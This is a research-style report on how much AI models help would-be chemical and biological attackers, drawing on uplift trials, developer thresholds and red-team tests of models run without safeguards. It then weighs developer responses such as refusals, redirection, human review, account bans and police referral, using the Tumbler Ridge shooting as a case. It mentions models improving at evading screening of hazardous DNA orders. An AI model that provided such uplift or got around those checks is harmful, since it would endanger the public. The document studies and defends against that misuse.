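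Her explanation has as much to do with organisations as with individual talent. She argues that a programme succeeds to the extent that its members can create knowledge and share it with one another. This takes stable teams, competent managers and people who discuss what went wrong. A covert programme struggles to provide these conditions because the measures that hide it from outsiders also keep its own members apart.

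Aum suffered from some of these problems. Bleek believes that it avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria because it feared the authorities would trace an attack back to it. Global Security Newswire reports that the cult's leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. This may be why the cult went ahead even though it could have seen from the healthy mice that its product did not work.

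If Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a stolen document or a chatbot's answer is less useful to a beginner than it seems. An attacker can try to make up for missing skill by recruiting someone who has it, but every recruit is another person who might reveal the plot.

Her critics reply that modern tools reduce the need for tacit knowledge. Laboratories can buy kits for procedures that used to require long practice, machines do some of the delicate work, and companies do other parts for a fee. Bajema and Zarka quote the view that the life sciences are becoming "more plug and play". They also accept that AI can put some expert insights into words and suggest what to try when an experiment goes wrong. Cloud labs take this further, although Defense One noted in 2024 that access to laboratories was still a hurdle.

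Bajema and Zarka answer that new tools can create a need for new tacit knowledge, because people have to learn to work with them, and that AI cannot do a technician's manual work. They expect the latter to change if AI becomes part of capable robots. Their position seems reasonable, but it rests on the opinions of experts they consulted for a study published in September 2025. Their point about manual work is also weaker where an attacker can hire a technician.

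Another objection is that the governments in these cases often wanted arsenals, so their failures were judged by a demanding standard. Ackerman and colleagues point out that a small cell is dangerous if it can get and use any agent at all, whereas a state is more worrying for what it might do on an industrial scale or with new agents. In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in an Oregon town with salmonella and made 751 people ill, though nobody died. They needed far less skill than a Soviet weapons laboratory. Tacit knowledge is therefore a stronger barrier to mass killing than to biological attacks in general.

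### How few cases there are

The number of past cases depends on what counts as a case. *Toxic Terror*, a book of case studies, cites a 1994 study that found more than 244 incidents of chemical and biological terrorism in 26 countries since the First World War. The study used a broad definition that included deliberate contamination of food, water and drugs, and 30 per cent of the incidents were only threats.

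Under stricter definitions, almost no cases remain. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, knew of only one group that had tried to use biological agents to kill on a large scale. His article came out that summer, a few months before the anthrax letters. Bleek later counted two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or airborne biological weapons, namely Aum's and the letters.

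Chemical attacks are less rare but also hard to generalise from. In 1995, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations warned in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway had given other terrorists ideas and a road map. The most serious later example is Islamic State, which made sulphur mustard and used it in Iraq and Syria. It controlled whole cities at the time, including their laboratories and factories, so its success is weak evidence of what a group in hiding could do.

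There have been too few attempts to work out how often attackers fail at each stage, so any calculation that needs those figures has to rely on judgement. Early failures also make the later barriers hard to assess. If Aum never had harmful bacteria, it never properly tested whether it could mass-produce or spread them. Bleek's belief that Aum would have failed at those stages too is plausible, but it concerns something that did not happen.

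The known cases are also a biased sample. *The Aftermath of Aum Shinrikyo*, a commentary on the attack, observes that there may be many failures nobody has heard of but no hidden successes, at least among chemical attacks and attacks with many casualties. The public record therefore probably makes attackers look more successful than they are. It also doesn't show where the unknown attempts ended. Some people may have given up while reading, and others after ruining their first experiment. A defender would want to know which was more common.

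Experts cannot fully make up for this lack of evidence. Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody who worked on their schema has planned or carried out a biological attack. The participants had to reason from past cases and by deduction, and a more motivated attacker might find a path none of them had thought of.

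## At which stages does AI help an attacker?

AI helps most with choosing a weapon, planning and finding information. The evidence that it helps with laboratory work is much weaker, and the best trial of this used models from mid-2025. Nearly all the research concerns biology, so the evidence on chemical and nuclear weapons is mostly expert opinion.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes three main ways to test for such help: benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. In a controlled study, researchers give some people the model and others only ordinary resources, such as internet search, and compare how well the two groups do. Only a controlled study measures uplift directly, because a model may contain information that its users never get out of it or could easily have found without it.

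### Planning and information

The first controlled studies found that AI gave attackers little help. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published in 2024 by RAND, an American research institute, small teams planned an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. The models sometimes refused to help, so the study came closer to measuring the help an ordinary user could get than the models' full capabilities.

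In its 2024 experiment with 100 people, OpenAI gave the biologists with doctorates a version of GPT-4 that would answer dangerous questions. Access to GPT-4 raised their accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of students by 0.25 points. Neither gain was statistically significant.

By 2025 the results were less reassuring. Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use its model Claude without safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering key steps in acquiring the weapon. The control group averaged 25 per cent, people with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 per cent, and people with the stronger Claude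 Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent.

These groups were so small that one or two unusually able people could have noticeably changed an average. The trial also produced only plans, and Anthropic had reported that even the best plan from a similar trial earlier that year contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Still, Anthropic said in its *System card* (2025), the report published with the new models, that it could not rule out that Opus 4 provided enough uplift to require stronger safeguards under its policy, and it released the model with those safeguards.

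*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. Novices attempted eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, and those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts who had used only the internet were available for four of the task sets, and the novices with language models beat the experts on three of the four.

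The models often did even better alone. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the novices were not getting as much help from the models as they could. If so, people could get more help from the same models by learning to use them better, and a test at release could miss some of that help.

### Laboratory work

Someone who gets a correct answer from an AI model still has much to do before they have a biological product. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do that work. The researchers worked at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts. Their funders included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, which each had one representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

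The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they worked independently on five tasks. Three of these made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together, these three tasks used a harmless virus common in gene therapy to model building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

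All participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but almost no other guidance. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers, the separate models that flag or block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

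Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference.

The results for individual tasks appear to favour AI slightly. In the group with language models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Those with language models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in success rates was wider and significant, at 79.7 per cent against 62.5 per cent. No other task showed a significant difference.

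Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI most likely helped a little, but the data also fit the possibility that it slightly reduced the chance of success or raised it more than two and a half times.

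Small gains could compound over a long route. If AI made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, success at all three would be nearly three times as likely. The same statistical model put the gain for the whole core sequence at only 1.32, which shows no sign of compounding, but a trial with nine successes in total could hardly have detected it.

People with AI tended to get further even when they did not finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group got that far at 21 of them. This may matter more than the main result if an attacker has more than eight weeks, although someone who fails at a later step still has no virus.

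The chat records help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells, but when participants had to assemble DNA, the models often got sequences and materials wrong, and beginners have trouble spotting such errors. Participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some tacit knowledge is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

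More than half of the people without AI managed to grow the cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor. This counts against the idea that tacit knowledge keeps beginners out, because it suggests that a patient beginner with internet access and a good laboratory can learn at least one supposedly difficult skill.

### Why the trial does not settle the question

The trial was too small to measure AI's effect reliably at the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is good evidence against the dramatic effect that many people expected, but it is too weak to show that AI had no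 effect.

The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Participants had a free, stocked laboratory and no need for secrecy, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials, work in secret and connect the separate tasks without those simplifications. But he might also be more motivated, take longer or get better at using AI. In the trial, 40 per cent of the people with language models never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine, although heavier users did no better at growing cells.

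Even a precise result would have applied only to the models of mid-2025. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's senior authors wrote that companies had released four new frontier models during the trial. He proposed running a trial about every six months to check whether benchmarks still predict practical help. He thought the $1.9 million cost of this trial was less of an obstacle than finding people able to run it.

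Forecasters had expected AI to do much better. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 per cent, so knowing the subject evidently did little to help them judge what beginners could do.

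The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. Among those who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. In a repeat of the trial, they expected 7 per cent of an AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. If a repeat instead found that 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 per cent.

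Nobody appears to have published such a repeat with 2026 models by early October 2026. Earlier hands-on laboratory studies are rare, and according to Hong and colleagues they were very small, short or both. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which about ten people with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure, some with OpenAI's o1 model and some without. The pilot was too small to produce a significant result.

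### What developers say about newer models

The main evidence on 2026 models comes from the companies that make them. Most large developers set thresholds in advance, meaning levels of ability at which they promise more testing or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares six companies' rules as of May 2025. All six had a version of the same threshold, which a model reaches when it significantly helps people with little expertise to make or use a biological weapon.

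OpenAI calls this level "High". A model reaches it by giving a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. That help is measured against the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, each in a series of small improvements could look harmless compared with the last, though the Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline may become less useful as other conditions change. OpenAI's next level, "Critical", applies if a model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention when connected to suitable equipment.

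OpenAI first treated a product as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It did so as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice in this way.

Anthropic's two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, cover only chemical and biological weapons, whereas its earlier ones also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team developing new weapons could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

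Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The summary states that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In the fuller discussion, Anthropic says that it is difficult to be fully confident of this, but that the model is generally more capable than earlier ones it had already treated as CB-1. The classification is therefore a decision to apply strong safeguards under uncertainty, and it does not prove that novices can now make weapons.

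The experts who tested a version without safeguards found it most useful in the early stages of the route and for peripheral tasks. They considered it very strong at selecting scenarios, handling logistics and keeping an operation secret, and very reliable for reviewing scientific literature. It was worse at judging its own plans. Its initial proposals were optimistic, and it understated practical obstacles until challenged. Some of its figures were guesses, and some were wrong by a factor of ten. As in the laboratory trial, people who already knew the subject were more likely to catch the errors.

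Anthropic asked these experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it a 4.

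Partly for this reason, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, though it held this view "with some uncertainty". It mentioned the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would notice. The margin may be narrow, because in June the company had said that the previous model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, and the experts rated the two models about equally.

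Models from the same company also differ. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It judged, again with some uncertainty, that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gave "limited" help to people who otherwise lacked the ability.

These judgements are informative because the company can test its models without safeguards and outsiders usually cannot. But they depend on small panels, and three chemists who disagree this much cannot establish how useful the model is for chemical weapons. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its product has crossed a threshold, and crossing it would be expensive for the company. That gives it some incentive to set the threshold high, although its cautious treatment of CB-1 suggests that it does not always resolve uncertainty in its own favour.

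### The Vienna survey

Bajema and Zarka took a different approach and asked specialists how AI might affect each stage over the next five to ten years. They spent a year on interviews, a survey of about 150 questions and a workshop. Between 20 and 42 people answered most of the core questions on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 those on biological weapons and 17 to 34 those on chemical weapons. Their main findings, including points from the interviews and workshop, were roughly these:

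| Stage | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Helps with simulation and component design | Helps generate ideas and search the literature | Helps predict toxicity and propose new agents |
| Acquisition | May help with sourcing, but cannot supply the nuclear material | Helps identify what is needed, but screening and lack of skill still limit it | Helps find materials and suppliers |
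| Production | Makes some manufacturing more efficient | Helps mainly well-resourced groups to automate and scale up | Improves processes, but handling remains dangerous |
| Weaponisation | Helps refine designs | Helps little, partly because relevant data are scarce | Gives some design help, but practical skill is still necessary |
| Delivery | Improves guidance and targeting | Helps with planning, but conditions are unpredictable | Helps with planning |

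Respondents expected the greatest near-term effects in planning, support for operations, and disinformation. Nearly all agreed that false information spread by AI could make a biological attack worse by confusing the public health response. This kind of help doesn't clearly fit any of the stages, because it adds to the harm without making the weapon easier to build.

Overall, Bajema and Zarka describe AI's effect so far as evolutionary rather than revolutionary. They call it "an accelerator, not an equaliser" because, in their view, it helps people who already have skills and resources work faster but doesn't remove the physical barriers.

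The survey covers all three weapon types, which no trial does, but it has serious limits. It dates from 2025, its respondents came mostly from the United States and allied countries, and they could skip questions. Bajema and Zarka report the answers as "most" or "a majority" without percentages, so a reader cannot tell a narrow majority from near-unanimous agreement. The virologists' poor forecasts are another reason for caution, though the virologists overestimated what AI and beginners could do, and a sceptical survey is more likely to have underestimated it.

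### SecureBio's warning

SecureBio, an organisation that develops biosecurity tests for AI models, is more worried. In *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, it argues that models are improving at many of the steps that could lead to biological misuse, including laboratory troubleshooting, redesigning proteins and evading the checks on orders for hazardous DNA. These tasks used to take years of training. The title refers to Claude Mythos, whose ability to find weaknesses in software caught governments unprepared in 2026. SecureBio thinks AI could catch them unprepared in biology too.

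Its main evidence is its Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several benchmarks into a single score. Scores rise clearly from one generation of models to the next, but some newer models score lower than their predecessors because they refuse more of the questions. Because a refusal lowers the score even if the model knows the answer, the index may understate what a model without safeguards could do.

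SecureBio and Bajema and Zarka disagree less than it seems. SecureBio accepts that harm in biology "requires physical execution", including materials, equipment and laboratory work. It also expects dangerous ability to develop gradually, with no single clear line. Bajema and Zarka accept that AI makes early research much faster and that their assessment could soon be out of date. They and SecureBio differ mostly over how much better answers from AI will change what happens in a laboratory.

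The trials so far support SecureBio's view on information and Bajema and Zarka's on practical work. Zhang and colleagues found that AI made novices about four times as accurate at computer tasks, while Hong and colleagues found a gain of perhaps 1.4 times in the laboratory. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the tasks and participants differed, but the gap is wide enough that a rising benchmark score is a poor guide to how many more people could produce a weapon. The gap may narrow, however. One reason the laboratory group struggled was that the models gave wrong answers, and the benchmarks show newer models overcoming that kind of weakness.

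### Novices, experts and states

Most of the trials tested novices, who have the most to learn and are by far the most numerous. Bajema and Zarka report a common objection from their experts that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot put the answers into practice. The laboratory trial partly supports this, since about 95 per cent of the people with AI failed to complete the core sequence. But even a low success rate could matter if very many people have access to AI and some of them want to do harm and can get a laboratory.

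People with some training may gain more from AI, because they can ask better questions and notice bad answers. The survey's respondents thought that in biology AI would most help state programmes and scientists who lack knowledge of weapons, and that in chemistry it would most help people with some background in the subject. Safeguards are difficult to design for people with some training, because they are much harder to tell apart from legitimate researchers than a beginner who asks how to make a weapon.

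AI helps experts at the planning stage. In a 2025 trial, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 did about twice as well at planning how to reconstruct a virus as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, experts again did significantly better with AI, but nobody produced a fully workable plan. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on that model, says that the model favoured complicated approaches over practical ones and could not reliably tell workable ideas from unworkable ones.

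An exercise reported in Anthropic's September card suggests that AI can also help experts work outside their specialty. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team with a general microbiologist beat one of the specialists' teams on every measure. If this also holds for harmful work, a group may no longer need to recruit an expert in exactly the right field, and would avoid one of the risks of exposure that come with recruitment. However, five teams and one defensive task are not much evidence.

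There seem to be no public trials of whether AI helps experts in a physical laboratory. METR explains that these would be harder to run than the trial with novices because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and potentially dangerous results require stricter oversight. Yet developers' higher thresholds, CB-2 and Critical, are largely about experts.

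The only evidence on how AI would help states is expert judgement. Bajema and Zarka's interviewees thought that technically advanced states had the most to gain, because they can build their own AI systems and train them on secret data. AI could speed up their research, production and delivery systems. Making public chatbots refuse dangerous questions does little to slow a government that has its own AI. But governments that already have effective methods may see little reason to change them, and AI specialists rarely work in the same teams as weapons scientists. These bureaucratic obstacles, which nobody can create deliberately, may slow states more than any safeguard does.

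## What can a developer do while someone is only considering an attack?

A developer can decline to answer, point the person to human help, have its staff read the conversation, close the account or tell the police. The later responses in this list do more harm when the person is innocent, and at this stage most people who look suspicious are innocent. Acting this early is still worth trying, because AI models already help with choosing a weapon and planning.

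### What a developer can see

Someone who is considering an attack may tell a chatbot that he wants to kill people. He may keep returning to past massacres and their perpetrators, or ask how poison compares with explosives or disease. Innocent people write all of these things too. A novelist may write threats for a character, and a student writing about Aum Shinrikyo may ask why it turned from bacteria to nerve agent. After an attack in the news, a frightened person may ask which weapon could kill the most people in her city. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that its users discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways.

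A stated intention is the most informative of these signs, but people also make threats in anger, quote others and joke. Some are distressed by violent thoughts that they would never act on. A careful attacker can leave out his purpose. His questions need not be technical either, so a classifier for dangerous chemistry or biology may flag nothing.

A developer can learn more from a pattern of messages than from a single one. OpenAI says that a message may seem harmless on its own but more worrying as part of a long conversation, or of several. A student writing an essay about massacres will usually lose interest once it is finished, but a novelist may continue for a year. To tell the novelist from an attacker, a developer has to connect and analyse much more of what each person writes.

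### Declining to answer

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully help someone commit violence. It allows neutral questions about violence but aims to keep operational detail out of the answers. Anthropic and Google also prohibit people from using their models to plan violence or develop weapons.

Comparisons between methods are harder to handle, because they can help someone choose a weapon without containing any instructions. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*, ChatGPT would also limit "detailed comparisons on scale of harm", which OpenAI thinks could make an attacker more notorious. Someone choosing a weapon would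 want the same comparisons, so the rule obstructs ideation whether or not OpenAI intended that.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) explains that these limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and even when the information is available elsewhere online. The developer doesn't have to distinguish novelists from attackers because it refuses both. An attacker can still find the information in a history book, so the limits probably prevent little uplift.

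OpenAI also said that ChatGPT would answer more cautiously if someone's recent chats showed warning signs of violence. This approach is closer to pathway defeat in the military sense, because it depends on evidence about a particular person. But OpenAI did not define the warning signs, and a user who triggers the cautious answers by mistake may never find out why they have become less helpful.

Refusals may also become less reliable over time. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its model's safety performance could get worse during longer interactions. Someone considering an attack might talk to a chatbot for days or weeks.

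### Redirecting people to human support

Redirection is meant to weaken a person's wish to attack, which a refusal does not address, so it could lead them to choose to give up the idea.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand start-up, to direct users to crisis support if they seem at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. The Star's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reported in April that ThroughLine was exploring a similar service for violent extremism. It was in talks with the Christchurch Call, an initiative that governments and technology companies formed after a gunman murdered 51 people at mosques in Christchurch in 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the initiative in November 2023, according to GZERO Media's *Call to crack down on terrorist content*.

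Under the proposal, ThroughLine would build a chatbot to intervene, with guidance from the Christchurch Call. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Companies Gear To Tackle Extremism With An Intervention Tool* describes the approach as engagement, triage (sorting people by how urgently they need help) and referral. It reports that ThroughLine's existing network includes more than 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. The network's size is weak evidence of how well it would work for extremists, because someone drawn to political violence would need different specialists from someone with an eating disorder.

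It is unclear how far the project had got by April. ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, told The Star that the company would "like to move toward" it, but OECD's *New Zealand Develops AI Tool to Redirect Extremist Users to Deradicalization Support* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a tool already in testing.

Earlier schemes provide only modest evidence that redirection works. In the mid-2010s Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company, and Moonshot, a British organisation that counters online extremism, developed the Redirect Method. People who searched for Islamic State material saw advertisements that led to videos undermining the group's claims. When RAND researchers assessed an American version in 2018, they could count clicks and views but not tell whether anyone had changed their mind.

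Evidence from efforts against child sexual abuse material is somewhat better, because researchers can count searches for it. Pornhub's British site used a warning message and chatbot to direct people who searched for such material to a confidential helpline. University of Tasmania researchers evaluated the intervention and reported in 2024 that these searches had fallen. The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

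OpenAI adopted a similar warning in November 2026, with advice from Joel Scanlan, one of the Tasmanian researchers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports that users who ask for child sexual abuse material see a message pointing them to specialised support and lose access to their accounts for 24 hours. Such warnings may be less likely to deter an extremist who is proud of his cause and believes the people offering help are his enemies.

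A chatbot also has to recognise when to offer help. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, used over a dozen accounts to test ChatGPT's teen version. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), when the conversation turned to eating disorders, self-harm or suicide, ChatGPT could not be relied on to point the user to a helpline or a professional. OpenAI said the tests did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work. It is probably even harder to recognise that someone seriously intends to carry out an attack.

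Redirecting someone by mistake does little harm, since a novelist who sees a helpline number can ignore it. Ending the conversation is harsher. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that OpenAI said in October that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone appeared to be fixating on violence, and that it might pause the account if this kept happening. Ending the chat prevents the chatbot from feeding an obsession, but could also cut off an isolated person from the only place where anyone was suggesting help.

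### Human review and the base-rate problem

OpenAI's automated systems scan conversations for signs of violence and other misuse. When they flag one, trained staff read it in context and consider the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, act on it or send it for deeper investigation. OpenAI says people have to do this because automated systems may not fully capture intent or nuance. Human review is also necessary because so few users are would-be attackers that most flags are false.

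Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 100 million users and 50 of them intend an attack. A detector catches 90 per cent of the 50 and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. It finds 45 would-be attackers but also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in 200 is correct.

Now suppose human reviewers keep 95 per cent of the true flags and only 1 per cent of the false ones. About 43 would-be attackers and 100 innocent people remain flagged, so about 30 per cent of the remaining flags are right. The reviewers have wrongly dismissed two would-be attackers, which brings the total missed to seven.

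| | Real intent | No real intent | Share with real intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 50 | 99,999,950 | 0.00005% |
| After the detector | 45 | about 10,000 | 0.45% |
| After human review | about 43 | about 100 | about 30% |

The second step may be too optimistic, because the innocent people who reach the reviewers are those whose chats look most like an attacker's, such as a novelist writing a convincing villain. If the reviewers kept 10 per cent of the false flags instead of 1 per cent, about 1,000 innocent people would remain and only about 4 per cent of the remaining flags would be right.

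The result would be equally poor if the reviewers were as good as first assumed but only five users had real intent. Far fewer people have tried to use CBRN weapons than have planned shootings, so a system that works tolerably well for violence in general could still be wrong nearly every time it flags someone for planning a chemical or biological attack.

A developer could afford to have all 10,000 conversations read, which would take three people about a year at half an hour per conversation. The errors become harmful when the developer acts on them. Showing all 10,000 people a helpline number would do little harm, but the developer could hardly send the police to 10,000 homes. Even after the better of the two reviews, the police would visit about 100 innocent people to reach 43 would-be attackers. Many people would accept that to prevent an attack that could kill thousands, but fewer would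 if most of the 43 were never going to get a weapon.

### Closing the account

OpenAI says it aims to revoke access immediately when it finds a violation serious enough for a ban. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones, and users can appeal.

A mass shooting in Canada showed how little a ban may achieve on its own. The attacker used firearms, not CBRN weapons, but much of the 2026 debate about early warnings has been about this case. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Malay Mail's *OpenAI says it would now alert police over potential threats* (2026) recounts that she killed two relatives at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, before killing herself.

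OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". *OpenAI flagged, banned Canada mass shooting suspect months before attack* (Seal, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police. OpenAI decided not to alert them because it had not identified credible or imminent planning.

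Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI discovered her second account only after the police had named her. Under the 2014 definition of pathway defeat, the ban complicated her progress, but only slightly. It may also have taught her to be more careful. Even a ban that works can send a user to another company's model, where the first developer can no longer see what they write.

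She also left signs outside ChatGPT. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) describes an account she used on the gaming platform Roblox in a game about a shooting spree, and posts attributed to her on a website devoted to gore and death. OpenAI could see only what she did on ChatGPT. By banning her without telling anyone, it kept that information from the police, who might have been able to connect it with the other signs.

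By late February OpenAI had not shared the conversations with the public or the Canadian government, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI's threshold was bad or its staff misapplied a sensible one.

### Telling the police

In 2025, OpenAI required signs of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before it would refer an account to the police. It told CityNews that it tried not to over-enforce its policies, citing privacy and the distress an unannounced police visit can cause.

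OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter on 26 February 2026 that it had since changed its criteria, and that under the new criteria it would refer the account it had banned. Mental health and behavioural specialists help with difficult cases, and the criteria better account for users who don't mention a target, a method or a time. The April policy kept the words "imminent and credible" but described the criteria as flexible.

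"Imminent" fits a person with a gun much better than someone considering a biological weapon, who may be years from an attack, if he ever gets that far. Taken literally, the threshold would almost never allow OpenAI to report someone who is only considering an attack. The flexible criteria might, but OpenAI has not explained how they would apply to a serious but distant threat.

OpenAI said in October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. These cover violence in general, and Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no earlier figure for comparison. The review process is much better than the one in the illustration if most of the referrals led police to real threats, and worse if nearly all of them led to people who had only been venting. OpenAI has promised its first regular report on the subject, with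 "relevant data", in early 2027, but it is not yet clear whether that will include outcomes.

OpenAI has added a step short of calling the police when the user is a teenager. In July 2026 it began notifying parents with linked accounts if it deactivated their child's account for breaking its rules on violence. DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT'de şiddet ihlaline karşı OpenAI'dan ebeveynlere erken uyarı* reports that OpenAI worked on this with Moonshot, whose founder said such alerts give families a chance to act early. Parents know far more about their child than a reviewer does, and their questions are less frightening than a police officer's. But some parents share their child's views, and others may be in danger themselves.

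### Should developers have a duty to warn?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April 2026 for not alerting the police. The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Families then sued OpenAI for negligence, claiming that the account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it saw no credible planning. The province also sued in California in September. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable.

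JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026) considers it uncertain whether OpenAI had any duty to report under existing law. The obvious precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who learns that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A chatbot company lacks a therapist's training and usually has no named victim to protect, but it does keep a written record of everything the user told it.

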